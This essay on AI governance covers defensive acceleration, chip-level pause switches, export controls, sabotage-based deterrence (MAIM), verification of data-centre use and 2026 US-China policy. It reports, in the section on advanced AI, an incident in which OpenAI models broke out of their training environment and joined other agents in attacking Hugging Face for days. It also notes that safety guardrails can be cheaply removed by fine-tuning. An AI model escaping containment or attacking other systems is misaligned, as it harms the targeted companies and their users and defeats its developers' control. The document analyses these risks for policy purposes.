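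Speeding up the defence could close the window on its own, but the defence would have to arrive four years early. Funding can sometimes speed up a technology by that much. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goals forward by at least a decade. But rivalry with an enemy drove both, and they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, which few protective technologies will ever get. Smaller sums should achieve the most in neglected fields, where researchers learn the most from the first studies. New funding is also easier to secure than a ban, because researchers welcome grants and resist cuts to their field.

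### One willing funder is enough

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse for a beneficial technology, because only one state needs to create it. Suppose a defence has a true value of 1 and states judge it with the same errors as in the earlier model. A single state would wrongly pass it over about 16 per cent of the time. Two states would both pass it over 2.5 per cent of the time, and all four of a group of four about once in 1,600 cases. Sandberg adds that it helps if the funders think differently. If they all relied on the same bad advice, extra funders would make no difference.

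Funding a technology without international agreement helps only if the technology really is beneficial, and a funder who is mistaken about that is just as free to go ahead. Hiram Maxim believed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to build a stealth bomber.

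A state may also recognise a good defence but hope that another state will pay for it. Suppose a defence costs 10 and would be worth 4 to each of ten states. Together they would gain 40, but none would pay for it alone. If one of them is large enough to gain 15, it will pay the whole cost, and the other nine will benefit for free. The United States was in a similar position with CFCs, since its own expected benefits far exceeded its costs. If no state is that large, three could split the cost, each paying about 3.3 for a gain of 4. A small coalition can therefore achieve the same result as a universal treaty, provided its members can agree how to split the cost.

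### Substitutes that spread by price

Solar power shows how far a technology can spread once it is cheap. The price of solar modules has fallen by 20 per cent with each doubling of total shipments. At that rate, a clean technology that starts at five times the price of a dirty one would match it after a little more than seven doublings, when total shipments have grown about 150-fold. The first doublings involve small volumes, so a few enthusiastic buyers can pay for them. Once the clean technology is cheaper, people switch to save money, including in countries that would never sign a climate treaty. The last stage may be slower, because falling demand also makes the dirty fuel cheaper.

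Encryption that withstands quantum computers is another defence that a state can adopt alone. Sandberg describes the US National Security Agency, Google and others racing to put it in place before powerful quantum computers arrive. Messages that must stay secret for years need it well before then, because an eavesdropper can store them now and decrypt them later. If such computers arrive in year 10 and a message must stay secret for eight years, the sender has to switch by year 2. A government can switch in time whatever its rivals do, but its messages to an ally that has not switched remain exposed.

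### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has turned this approach into a political programme. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The aim is to build tools that are naturally better at protecting people than at harming them, and that don't depend on good people or good AI systems being in charge. These tools include defences against disease, cyberattack, physical attack and manipulation.

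Buterin values decentralisation because central authorities can be the source of danger. He points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. He also thinks that where attack is easy, someone is likely to take permanent control by offering protection.

In his main illustration, a dangerous virus appears in 2042. Pocket devices detect it in the air, buildings already filter their air heavily, and laboratories anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when the device warns them and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months. The arithmetic is plausible. If each case would otherwise infect four people and filtering halves that to two, a 60 per cent response reduces it to 0.8,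 assuming that those who follow the advice infect nobody. A city could achieve this even if its neighbours did nothing, though it would keep importing cases.

Buterin rejects a general slowdown. He argues that delay has serious downsides and that it is unstable because whoever cheats most skilfully gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, and gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example.

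Funding such tools is harder, because a company that gives up control of its product often loses the income from it. Buterin notes that the leading projects in vaccines and several other fields are proprietary. He wants new ways to fund public goods, including one in which jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands more.

### The pause button

Buterin thought the most compelling objection came from people who expect powerful AI soon. They said the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years, but that it must also slow the dangerous technology down if AI will match people in three years and far exceed them three years later. Buterin conceded that his original essay had no real plan for slowing it.

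Buterin's first answer is legal liability for harm. It would fall on the users of AI, its developers, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. But he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and liability law does not apply to them.

If liability proved too weak, he would give the world the ability to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not stop one country's data centres and leave another's running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

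A two-year pause, added to the faster defence in the baseline example, would move *A* from year 10 to year 12 and close the window. A one-year pause would still leave the world exposed for a year.

Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop the machines by withholding its signature. If each has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency, at least one would withhold its signature in 97 per cent of real emergencies. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any year, the machines will stop needlessly in about one year in seven.

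The pause still requires agreement, though among fewer parties. Suppose a coalition owns 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a holdout owns the other 30 per cent, on chips without the lock. A pause that cut the coalition's computing power by 95 per cent would leave it with 3.5 per cent of the original total, against the holdout's 30. No government would accept that, so every state with a large stock of AI chips has to take part, and inspectors have to verify that it does. States with few chips can stay out, which is one advantage of aiming for a cut of 90 to 99 per cent. Buterin would rather do the hard work of organising equal limits on everyone than have one side dominate.

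He also calls the pause a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The pause is useful only if someone uses the time to build defences, and critics doubt that those defences would be strong enough against advanced AI.

### Chokepoints and leads

A coalition may be able to slow a holdout without its agreement. In the earlier example, a delay would have held the technology back until year 13, but a holdout was due to reach it in year 11, before the defence was ready in year 12. Suppose the coalition can set the holdout back to year 15 by withholding something it needs. The defence would then be ready before anyone had the technology.

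| Policy | Coalition arrives | Holdout arrives | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restraint nor export controls | 10 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Export controls only | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Restraint only | 13 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Both | 13 | 15 | 13 | −1 |

Export controls alone do not shorten the window, because the coalition itself still creates the danger in year 10. If the coalition also restrains its own development, the controls have the same effect as if the holdout had signed.

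ASML's lithography machines are the best-known chokepoint of this kind. But when Nielsen asked people why the company's monopoly existed, they confidently gave him different reasons. Governments may therefore find it hard to create another chokepoint when they need one. Smuggling and the holdout's own investment also weaken a chokepoint over time, as critics of the American chip controls argue.

A leading state can use a chokepoint to hold back its rivals and give itself time to be cautious. Bostrom warned in 2019 that the leader in a race to build superintelligence might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A state that is one year ahead faces that choice almost at once. If a chokepoint extends its lead to five years, it can spend three of them on safety and still finish first.

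The lead may be less secure than it appears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. It also points out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Rivals also have no guarantee that the leader will use its lead to improve safety.

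Even one scientist can delay a technology slightly. To those who say that somebody else will develop it if they do not, Bostrom replies that their work would be a waste of effort if it made no difference to when the technology arrived. If a dangerous technology carries a risk of 5 per cent a year, delaying it by one month while others build the defence avoids a risk of about 0.4 per cent.

### Force against holdouts

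Some proposals would coerce states that refuse to agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage in AI and then, in Buterin's summary, essentially force China to accept limits on its computers. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that force could be justified as a last resort against a country that refused to join temporary controls on dangerous nanotechnology. He considered a decision to continue without regulation an act of aggression, because it would endanger everyone more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought other states could then attack first, but should use no more force than necessary and perhaps compensate the country's people, who may bear little blame for their leaders' choice. He also wanted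 the public to debate such cases in advance, since democracies struggle to act before a threat is visible and the first visible demonstration might itself end humanity.

The argument is hard to fault if the danger is as great as Bostrom supposes, but a government has to estimate that danger, and its decision depends heavily on the estimate. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and an attack carries a 30 per cent chance of starting a war that would do 20, an expected harm of 6. If the attack cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50 per cent to 10, it prevents 40 units of expected harm and is clearly worthwhile. If it cuts the chance from 5 per cent to 1, it prevents only 4, which is less than the expected harm from war.

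Pre-emption is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. A rule that lets any powerful state attack on its own judgement makes it more likely that at least one will attack by mistake.

### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state would begin with covert interference in a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Under MAIM, states threaten to strike before a rival succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack.

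Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival built a system that could disarm it or escape control. They most want to deter AI research carried out entirely by AI, which could produce superintelligence quickly. They argue that sabotage is feasible because data centres are huge and hot, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

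States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite the attacks, and none of the three targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons when its programme began.

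The two-state race shows how much damage sabotage must threaten to deter racing. At the lower level of risk, a state got 7 by racing alone and 6 if both held back. If sabotage only stops the racer and leaves it with 6, racing is still worth trying, because the worst result is no worse than restraint. Three RAND researchers, including Michael Mazarr, made this objection to MAIM. If sabotage also destroyed equipment and left the racer with 3, it would deter racing if it had more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, which would have to divert money into protecting its data centres and would thereby reveal its intentions.

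Heavier damage makes escalation more likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see promise in deterrence but warn that it could deteriorate if AI projects became resistant to spies and hackers, leaving only the threat of missile strikes.

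MAIM also conflicts with ordinary protective measures, because a company that secures its models against thieves makes them harder for a foreign government to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Error is at least as serious a problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies detect 80 per cent of real cases but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. About three-quarters of their alarms would then be false. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that its forces no longer work, so that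 both sides enter a war expecting to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed warning steps and regular talks would reduce them. They are partly right, since governments would spy on each other and fear the worst even without a doctrine. But a state that has promised to strike at a certain point has more reason to act on a false alarm than one that has not. The warning steps and talks also depend on cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

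Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would start a war with another over apparently harmless research, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

A less provocative policy is for a state to make itself hard to defeat. Mazarr proposes that the United States promise not to attack China's AI programme and invite China to do the same. The United States would also keep up in AI, disperse and protect its data centres, and strengthen its infrastructure against cyberattacks and other disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience as a way to deter conflict without interrupting American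 progress. Most of these measures can be taken without other countries' consent. However, Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, and a sudden advance might leave too little time to prepare.

### When destruction keeps its advantage

Bostrom wrote in 2019 that differential technological development cannot by itself remove a lasting danger when protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. In the worst case, destruction still has the advantage over protection at technological maturity, when humanity is close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could achieve.

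Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Cities might never have a defence against such a weapon, in which case *D* would never arrive. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, the chance of one within fifty years would be about 92 per cent. A ten-year delay would make those fifty years start later but would not make them safer. For even a 50 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century, the world would need to reduce the annual risk to about 0.7 per cent.

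Delay is still useful, and people can sometimes keep a weapon difficult to make. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. But lasting safety would require police who could stop almost any individual and some authority that could stop states.

A country that policed its own citizens perfectly would still be exposed to people in countries that did not. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency, without their agreement, but he acknowledges that a world authority of any kind might become despotic. He also doubts that governments can wait until the danger is obvious, because negotiations may take decades and there may be little warning.

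### When one state is enough

A state can protect itself without agreement if an adequate defence is possible and works for whoever adopts it. Air filters and encryption mostly protect their users whatever neighbouring states do, while eradicating a disease depends on those states acting too. The defence must also leave rivals able to deter an attack, or they may respond by building more weapons.

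Somebody must gain enough from a defensive technology to pay for it, and money must be able to speed up its development. Drawing on earlier work about technological fixes, Sandberg expects the best results when the technology acts directly on the cause of the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and researchers are improving something that already exists. A vaccine against a familiar kind of virus fits this description.

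Finally, the defence must be ready in time, or the harm before it arrives must be bearable. One country's own efforts would still leave two years without a defence. It may reasonably accept that gap for a disease that would kill thousands, but if the danger could end civilisation, there is a 10 per cent chance that it would do so in those two years. Closing the gap would require bringing the defence forward by another two years, or delaying the danger in a way that the fastest developers accept or cannot avoid.

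## Does the argument hold for advanced AI?

Safety technologies for advanced AI are improved methods of training, testing and containing the systems, and they protect fully only if every developer uses them. But a state can build many defences alone, for example by repairing software or stockpiling protective equipment.

In an incident that became public in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and joined other AI agents in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented the attack, and better security at Hugging Face might have stopped it sooner. Hugging Face can improve its security without anyone's permission, but it cannot control how carefully OpenAI contains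 its models.

### Aligning one system does not align a rival's

AI alignment is the attempt to build systems whose goals match human values or interests. Nielsen points out that even complete success would leave what he calls the stability problem, because a developer that aligns its own system does not align its enemy's. Armed forces are very interested in AI, and he thinks it unlikely that every advanced system will respect human values. The number of developers will also grow, since a tiny team can often outperform a leading system a few years after it appears.

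Discovering an alignment method is close to a best-shot good, but using it everywhere is a weakest-link good. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and nine adopt a method that cuts their chance to 1 per cent. As with the ten states earlier, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 65 to 18 per cent. If five new developers enter the field without using the method, that chance rises to about 51 per cent, even though the nine adopters are as careful as before.

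*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives reasons to expect such developers. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) A system that understands biology well enough to cure diseases also understands how to cause them, so its developer has to add guardrails that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Armed forces and many open-source groups will not want the same guardrails as a company selling to the public. Guardrails are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. Nielsen sees a basic asymmetry between understanding reality, which is a clear goal that a developer can test against the world, and separating safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge, which depends on shifting opinion.

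He also argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model both safer and more capable.

Suppose a line of safety research cuts the chance that a developer will lose control of its system from 10 to 5 per cent, but also brings *A*, the date when the technology reaches a dangerous user, forward by a year. If the defences were due on the original date, the world now goes a year without them, at a further risk of 5 per cent. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, only slightly below the original 10 per cent.

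This is a good reason to choose safety research carefully, but not to abandon it. A developer that loses control of its system is among the first to suffer, so even a hostile government has a selfish reason to use methods that prevent loss of control. It has no such reason to install guardrails against misuse, because it may want a system that will design a weapon when told to. The stability problem is therefore more serious for misuse than for loss of control, and Nielsen worries more about misuse. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not they lost control of it.

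AI could also help build defences. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, partly because it could speed up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today, and he objects that AI might help attackers more than defenders. Yet he has come to think it plausible that differential technological development will be impossible without AI.

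### Can defences keep pace?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is pessimistic about defensive acceleration. It compares four possible futures:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| An American national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
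| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| An international "off switch", then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In the first future, defensive acceleration is a remedy for misuse. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release very capable models openly, which would give malicious users access to them. They doubt that defences could cope, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They also haven't seen a convincing account of how light regulation could last once AI became important to armies and economies. They grant that light regulation is easy to carry out and provokes other countries less than a national project would. In their research questions, they treat light measures mainly as a way to improve a bad situation or to prepare for a stronger policy, preferably the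 off switch.

Their ratings are judgements, and the case for defence looks quite different in biology and in computer security.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has the same worry about biology. In an August 2026 report, it argues that the main obstacle for attackers is missing knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders are held up mostly by factories and physical equipment. Suppose an attack requires 12 months of learning and 2 of laboratory work, and a defence requires 3 months of design and 15 of manufacturing. If AI cuts the learning and design time by two-thirds, the attack takes 6 months instead of 14 and the defence takes 16 instead of 18, so the defender's lag grows from 4 months to 10.

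In the same example, a government that kept factories ready could cut manufacturing to 4 months. The whole defence would then take 5 months and be finished before the attack. IFP therefore recommends reserve manufacturing capacity, stockpiles of respirators, cleaner indoor air and $80 million a year for an early-warning system that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in travellers and sewage. Respirators and clean air work against airborne diseases that nobody has yet identified. How urgent this is remains disputed. Studies up to mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on novices' ability to make biological weapons, but the models have improved since.

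Computer security is more promising, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner. IFP supports one proposal for a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software, and another to use AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents some common kinds of flaw.

Defenders have some time to do this. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models trail the best American ones by about eight months, and that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence double about every five months. The leading models should therefore be about three times as capable by the time others match their present level, so defenders who can use them will have better tools than most attackers. But the owners still have to install the repairs. If defenders need 12 months to repair the most important software after a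 new capability appears, an eight-month lead leaves four months in which attackers could exploit flaws that haven't been repaired. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones could add seven months to the lead, which would let defenders finish the repairs three months before other models catch up.

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar reached a similar view in 2025 of military cyber agents, AI systems that armed forces could use to attack computer networks autonomously. They consider a prohibition unworkable and favour defence combined with non-proliferation. Defence requires no agreement with the states that own such agents, but non-proliferation requires at least that those states keep the agents from spreading, with or without a formal agreement.

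A lead over rivals does not help when a system escapes from its own developer. The leading company is then the first dangerous user, so *A* is the date when that company builds the system, and defenders do not get the eight months. For example, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Defences have to be ready before the leading developer's next system is built, unless the developer contains it or waits.

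### What rivals could share

If every developer needs the same safety methods, one option is to share them. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

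Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether AI safety research could be shared in the same way. They consider four risks. Joint research might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The risks vary a good deal across the four areas they examine:

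| Area | Main concerns | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about AI systems | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies | Write down what all parties already know |
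| Shared computing power and software | A partner uses them to build more capable systems, or tampers with them | Share general testing software |
| Methods of evaluating models | Tests reveal how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities | Test for less sensitive faults, such as bias |

To find out how much harm a model could do, an evaluator has to find ways of getting its best performance. One such technique, telling the model to think step by step, improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their products. Testing a model's ability to attack power grids could also require detailed knowledge of how a country's grid works.

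Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easiest areas to share. Their study compares the risks of sharing but not the benefits, and neither area would make a rival's system much safer by itself. Protocols record what developers already know, and verification tools show whether developers have kept their promises. Both would be useful to governments that had reached an agreement. Sharing methods that change how a model behaves could do more for safety, but a method that works as training on human feedback did would also make the rival's system more capable.

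American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and Chinese scientists have been the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017. Their governments have cooperated much less, though they held talks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

### Who refused what in 2026

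In 2026 the strongest calls for restraint came from inside the AI industry. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development, especially the use of AI to do AI research. In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and warned that commercial competition could lead companies to neglect the dangers. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman then went to the United Nations to ask for oversight. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a more specific proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the United States and China to pause the most advanced research for a couple of years.

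The American government opposes international control of AI. In February its delegation to a summit in India spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 22 September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would instead watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Shortly before the speech, the leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

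Two days later Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for talks with Trump. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), confirmed the channel for reporting incidents and the AI dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November. As the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the US lead over China at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

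China speaks more warmly about cooperation. Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI and urged countries to develop it together. China's top diplomat has said the country is speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation, and at a Shanghai conference that month China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). These steps would spread access to AI and give China more influence over the rules for it, but they do not commit China to slowing down. Its absence from the call for binding measures suggests it is no more eager than the United States to accept limits.

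On 29 September Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
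- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary, with no common test or auditor. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the September meeting but did not sign. The accord covers no Chinese companies, although several leading Chinese developers have signed their own voluntary safety commitments.

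| Refusal in 2026 | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The United States rejects international control of AI | Restrictions |
| Trump will not slow American development | Restrictions |
| The United States and China do not join the call for binding measures | Restrictions and compulsory safety methods |
| Trump does not want to "open it up" to China | Sharing, which might include safety methods |
| Microsoft does not sign the accord | Voluntary safety methods |

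None of these refusals concerns a defence. A president who will not accept a slowdown can still pay for software repairs and respirators, and the same administration issued a rule on DNA screening in November. Defences usually fall behind because nobody has funded them or required their use. The refusals do more damage to the other half of the strategy, because the fastest developer still determines *A* and each company still decides how carefully to contain its own models.

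Robert Trager, who also worked on Bucknall's study, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs article, he proposes an international AI standards body, modelled partly on those that govern global finance. Standards are among the safest things for rivals to write together. They would be more demanding than a channel for reporting incidents, but governments and companies would still have to adopt them.

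### Preparing for a deal

IFP designed its 23 recommendations to be useful even if no deal follows. It interprets "pacing" as a conditional plan in which government and industry would agree in advance on thresholds for which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous. A company that crossed a threshold would have reasons to move researchers and computing power into applications of existing AI, safety research or defences. This is differential technological development within one industry, and IFP thinks AI could still advance much faster under the plan than it does today.

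American companies would be reluctant to accept such limits if Chinese companies did not, so the plan depends on checking what happens in foreign data centres. Present methods are crude. A government that wanted certainty today might need large-scale inspections, or might insist that data centres shut down. IFP therefore worries that pacing could become a polite word for a complete pause. It describes several less intrusive tools:

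- Meters outside the computers could record power use and other signs of what kind of work was going on.
- Secure components in the chips could confirm how they had been used without revealing the work itself.
- A monitor could automatically rerun a small sample of computing jobs to see whether they matched what the owner had declared.
- A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

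Even a small sample can catch a large violation. If a monitor reran one job in 200, chosen at random, a cheat who ran 1,000 forbidden jobs would have a 99 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and one who ran 100 would have a 39 per cent chance. The checks would miss an undeclared data centre, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to track where rivals keep their chips.

None of these tools is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying the use of AI chips. IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and charities to build and test the tools, including in a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify all the work. It also suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. The United States would use its new dialogue with China to draw up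 joint guidelines for managing rapid progress in AI and to prepare for verification.

Better tools would not settle how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither came from a scientist. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

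War on the Rocks also explains why the American lead matters to any deal. If both countries had to announce very large training runs in advance, both would gain from the warning as long as they expected to stay roughly level. But a country that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to take part, because it would lose some of its advantage. Trump's remark that a leader does not "open it up" follows the same reasoning.

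This creates a difficulty for IFP, which also wants the United States to tighten its controls on chips and chip-making machines. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that stricter controls could raise this to well over a hundred times. In the best case, it estimates, the US lead in models could grow from eight months to more than two years. The extra time would help defenders, and the leverage might persuade China to negotiate, as Salib hopes. But with a two-year lead, the United States might see even less reason to accept monitoring of its own data centres, and China would have less reason to believe that it would accept monitoring.
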